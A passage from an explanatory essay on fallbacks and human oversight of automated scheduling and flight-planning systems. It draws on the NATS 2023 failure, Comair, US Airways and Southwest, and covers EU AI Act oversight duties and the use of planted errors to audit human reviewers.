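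Managers began cancelling flights to "thin out the schedule" in the following days, once they realised baggage handling could not keep up. Eight flights left without bags because there was nobody to load them. Passengers across the network filed nearly 72,000 baggage claims. The investigation doesn't estimate how much disruption an earlier cut would have prevented, so it is only indirect evidence for cutting flights sooner.

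Managers can make an early cut more likely by agreeing on a trigger beforehand, such as a backlog of half the tipping point. They can also choose flights whose cancellation creates little extra work. If an airline cancels a flight from its hub together with the return flight, the aircraft and crew stay at the hub, whereas cancelling only the outward flight leaves the return flight without an aircraft or crew.

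Early warnings involve a similar trade-off. Most of the airlines and airports that spoke to the UK panel wanted to hear of a possible problem at once, even if engineers then fixed it before it caused any delays. NATS feared that such warnings could cause more disruption than they prevented. The panel sided with the airlines. A warning commits airlines to less than a cancellation does, since they can call in reserve crews and send them home again.

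### How large a manual fallback to keep

The share of normal work that a manual fallback can carry is

people available × decisions per person per hour / decisions needed per hour.

NATS staff could manually process about 60 flight plans an hour on seven terminals, or 7.5% of the 800 plans in a busy hour. The NATS control centre at Prestwick also had terminals, but its staff were trained only to make minor edits.

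NATS told the panel that raising manual capacity to 80% of the automatic system's would take about 200 more staff around the clock during the busiest seven months and cost £10.75 million a year. It also warned that so much typing would cause more errors and an unacceptable safety risk. The panel accepted that a fallback of this size was not justified.

Under the review-value test, the decision seems less clear-cut on cost alone. The panel put the total cost of the August failure at £75 million to £100 million. Assuming the larger fallback would have averted 80% of that, it would have saved £60 million to £80 million. The staff would then pay for themselves if such failures happened more often than about once every six or seven years. The program had halted in this way only once in almost five years of service, so the true rate could be well above or below that, although it should be lower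 now that NATS has corrected the fault.

NATS would have gained little from the extra staff. Its penalty for the year's missed performance targets was about £1.8 million, while the airlines lost about £65 million. An operator that weighs the cost of a fallback only against its own losses will keep a fallback too small to meet its customers' needs. The panel therefore recommended that the Civil Aviation Authority review the financial incentives.

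Some improvements cost far less than a larger fallback. A rule to call the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, after, say, one hour would have cost almost nothing. NATS called more than four hours after the halt, and Frequentis Comsoft estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes of the call. NATS recommended setting criteria for when to call and keeping all suppliers' emergency contacts in one document. Keeping a specialist engineer on site at both control centres at all times would have required 102 more staff and £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. It would have saved the engineer's 90-minute journey on the day of the failure, but the full restart that the engineer came to perform didn't work.

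A company also has to count the people who will be available. US Airways knew about its staff shortage and planned to cover it with overtime, which had worked at Thanksgiving. On December 25 it needed to fill more than 300 overtime shifts at Philadelphia and filled 45. It had also expected laid-off flight attendants to return. Of the 341 who had the right to come back in December, 229 did, and most needed refresher training and couldn't work over the holiday.

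Experienced staff also leave. The UK panel expected the people who know NATS's old flight-data systems to have retired by 2030. The replacement, which NATS had once hoped to introduce in the 2000s, is due the same year. Another delay could leave NATS running old software that few of its employees understand.

### Rehearsing the fallback

A fallback that worked in a mild test may still fail in a bad week. Comair's paper system worked during a power cut, and US Airways' overtime plan worked over Thanksgiving. Neither test included the conditions that later caused the trouble: scattered crews at Comair and exhausted goodwill at US Airways.

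A useful drill therefore starts with incorrect records. An airline could take the crew positions from a past storm, remove a tenth of them, and give its schedulers two hours to rebuild the next day's assignments without the software. The airline needs the number of correct repairs per hour for the sizing formula and its cancellation trigger. Staff at NATS would have learned from a four-hour drill that manual entry could keep up for only about two hours.

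Drills should also test equipment and communication. During the August failure, NATS briefed airlines and airports through a telephone conference system that could not cope with the demand. The panel thought realistic testing would have exposed this beforehand. It recommended regular industry-wide rehearsals, which it said were common in other sectors. A report on the NATS failure of December 2014 had already criticised the lack of joint planning.

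The Civil Aviation Authority's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL's August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025) reports that NATS, whose company NERL runs the system, led the first cross-industry rehearsal on February 24, 2025, and that the organisers plan one every year. In the authority's December 2025 status report of the same title, chief executive Rob Bishton writes that NATS's response to another incident, on July 30, 2025, prevented disruption like that of 2023. That response is encouraging, but it was to a single incident with a different fault, and the rehearsal was only one of many changes.

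### What the operators had changed by 2026

Comair made its crew program safer within weeks by splitting the transaction counter in two, so that pilots and flight attendants each had their own limit of 32,000 transactions a month, and by checking the count every day. It had already chosen a replacement, due by July 2005, with a backup as powerful as the main system and, according to Comair, no fixed limit on transactions.

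The daily count was useful only because Comair now knew about the limit. To find an unknown limit, an operator can run a copy of the software at two or three times its busiest recorded volume. TRACK had not handled more than 30,000 transactions in any month that year, so a test at 60,000 would have stopped the copy and revealed the limit before the storm.

The U.S. Department of Transportation relied on financial pressure at Southwest. It ordered the airline to reserve $90 million for $75 vouchers for passengers who arrive at least three hours late for a reason within its control. At that rate, a failure that delayed a million passengers would cost up to $75 million in vouchers. The department's announcement lists no required changes to crew software or scheduling procedures. Southwest separately announced in March 2023 that it would buy more de-icing equipment and upgrade its crew software.

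The UK has the most detailed record. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Addendum* (2026) reports that all 34 of the panel's recommendations are now complete or "embedded" in continuing policies and practices. The *Addendum* and the December 2025 report together list 15 as complete, 17 as embedded and two as partly complete and partly embedded.

A recommendation classed as "embedded" can still be years from producing a result. The label covers new enforcement powers for the regulator, which need legislation, and the review of NATS's financial incentives, on which the Civil Aviation Authority plans to decide in 2028. The authority also applied it to closer checks on how much traffic a new system could handle in fallback mode, although it still had to fill vacancies before it could begin them.

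The recommendation most relevant to manual fallback, a detailed review of how to keep as much airspace open as possible, was one of the last two to close. NATS had declared it complete by spring 2025, citing a review of its systems and a new Traffic Volume Manager post. The Civil Aviation Authority asked for more evidence and closed it only in June 2026, which is a good reason to have someone other than the operator check the work. The published updates don't include how many flight plans staff can now enter in an hour or whether NATS has built a quarantine, which was not among the numbered recommendations.

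### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

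The Act's high-risk uses include AI that makes decisions affecting the terms of people's employment, or that allocates tasks according to individual behaviour or personal traits. This would cover software that gives the best shifts to the fastest workers, but not software that only calculates how many cashiers a shop needs. The status of software that rosters crews based solely on qualifications, location and legal working hours is less certain.

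These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses, which include employment. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, they apply from August 2, 2028.

The Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise work through an app or website with automated monitoring or decisions, such as food delivery platforms. EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to write it into national law. Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask the platform to explain an automated decision and to have a person review it, and the platform must answer a request for review within two weeks.

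Ordinary demand forecasting mostly falls outside both laws, because they protect people from decisions about them, and a bad stock order mainly hurts the company that placed it. A retailer may therefore let software order umbrellas, or an airline may let it open and close booking classes, without giving anyone the power to intervene.

### Oversight in name only

A rule requiring human oversight can produce very little actual oversight. A company can give a reviewer only a few seconds per decision and still call it human review. The reviewer may then approve nearly everything and take the blame when something goes wrong. Managers may also accept riskier software because they believe somebody is checking it.

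This concern is part of the dispute over SMART. On October 13, 2026, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the $875 million system. Their letter, which Ortutay and Funk quote, says frontline safety staff apparently had "little to no input into SMART's development" and received limited training. It also says the software could interfere with controllers' decisions or invent safety-critical information.

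The FAA can answer that people decide whether to follow each recommendation. An audit could assess how much protection this provides by checking how often they reject recommendations, how long they take to decide, and what other information they can see. A low rejection rate could mean that the advice is good or that nobody is examining it.

Planted errors can help distinguish between these two explanations. Suppose a retailer adds 100 wrong orders to its reviewers' normal work over several months, and they catch 30. Their true catch rate is probably between 21% and 39%, and the company can use that figure in the review-value test. If they catch only one, the $2,000-a-day review in the earlier example is worth the money only if a $50 million error occurs more often than about once in 250 days. The company would do better to give the reviewers fewer orders and more time, or to spend the money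 on a cap or a faster way to stop the system. It also needs a reliable way to cancel the planted orders that reviewers miss.
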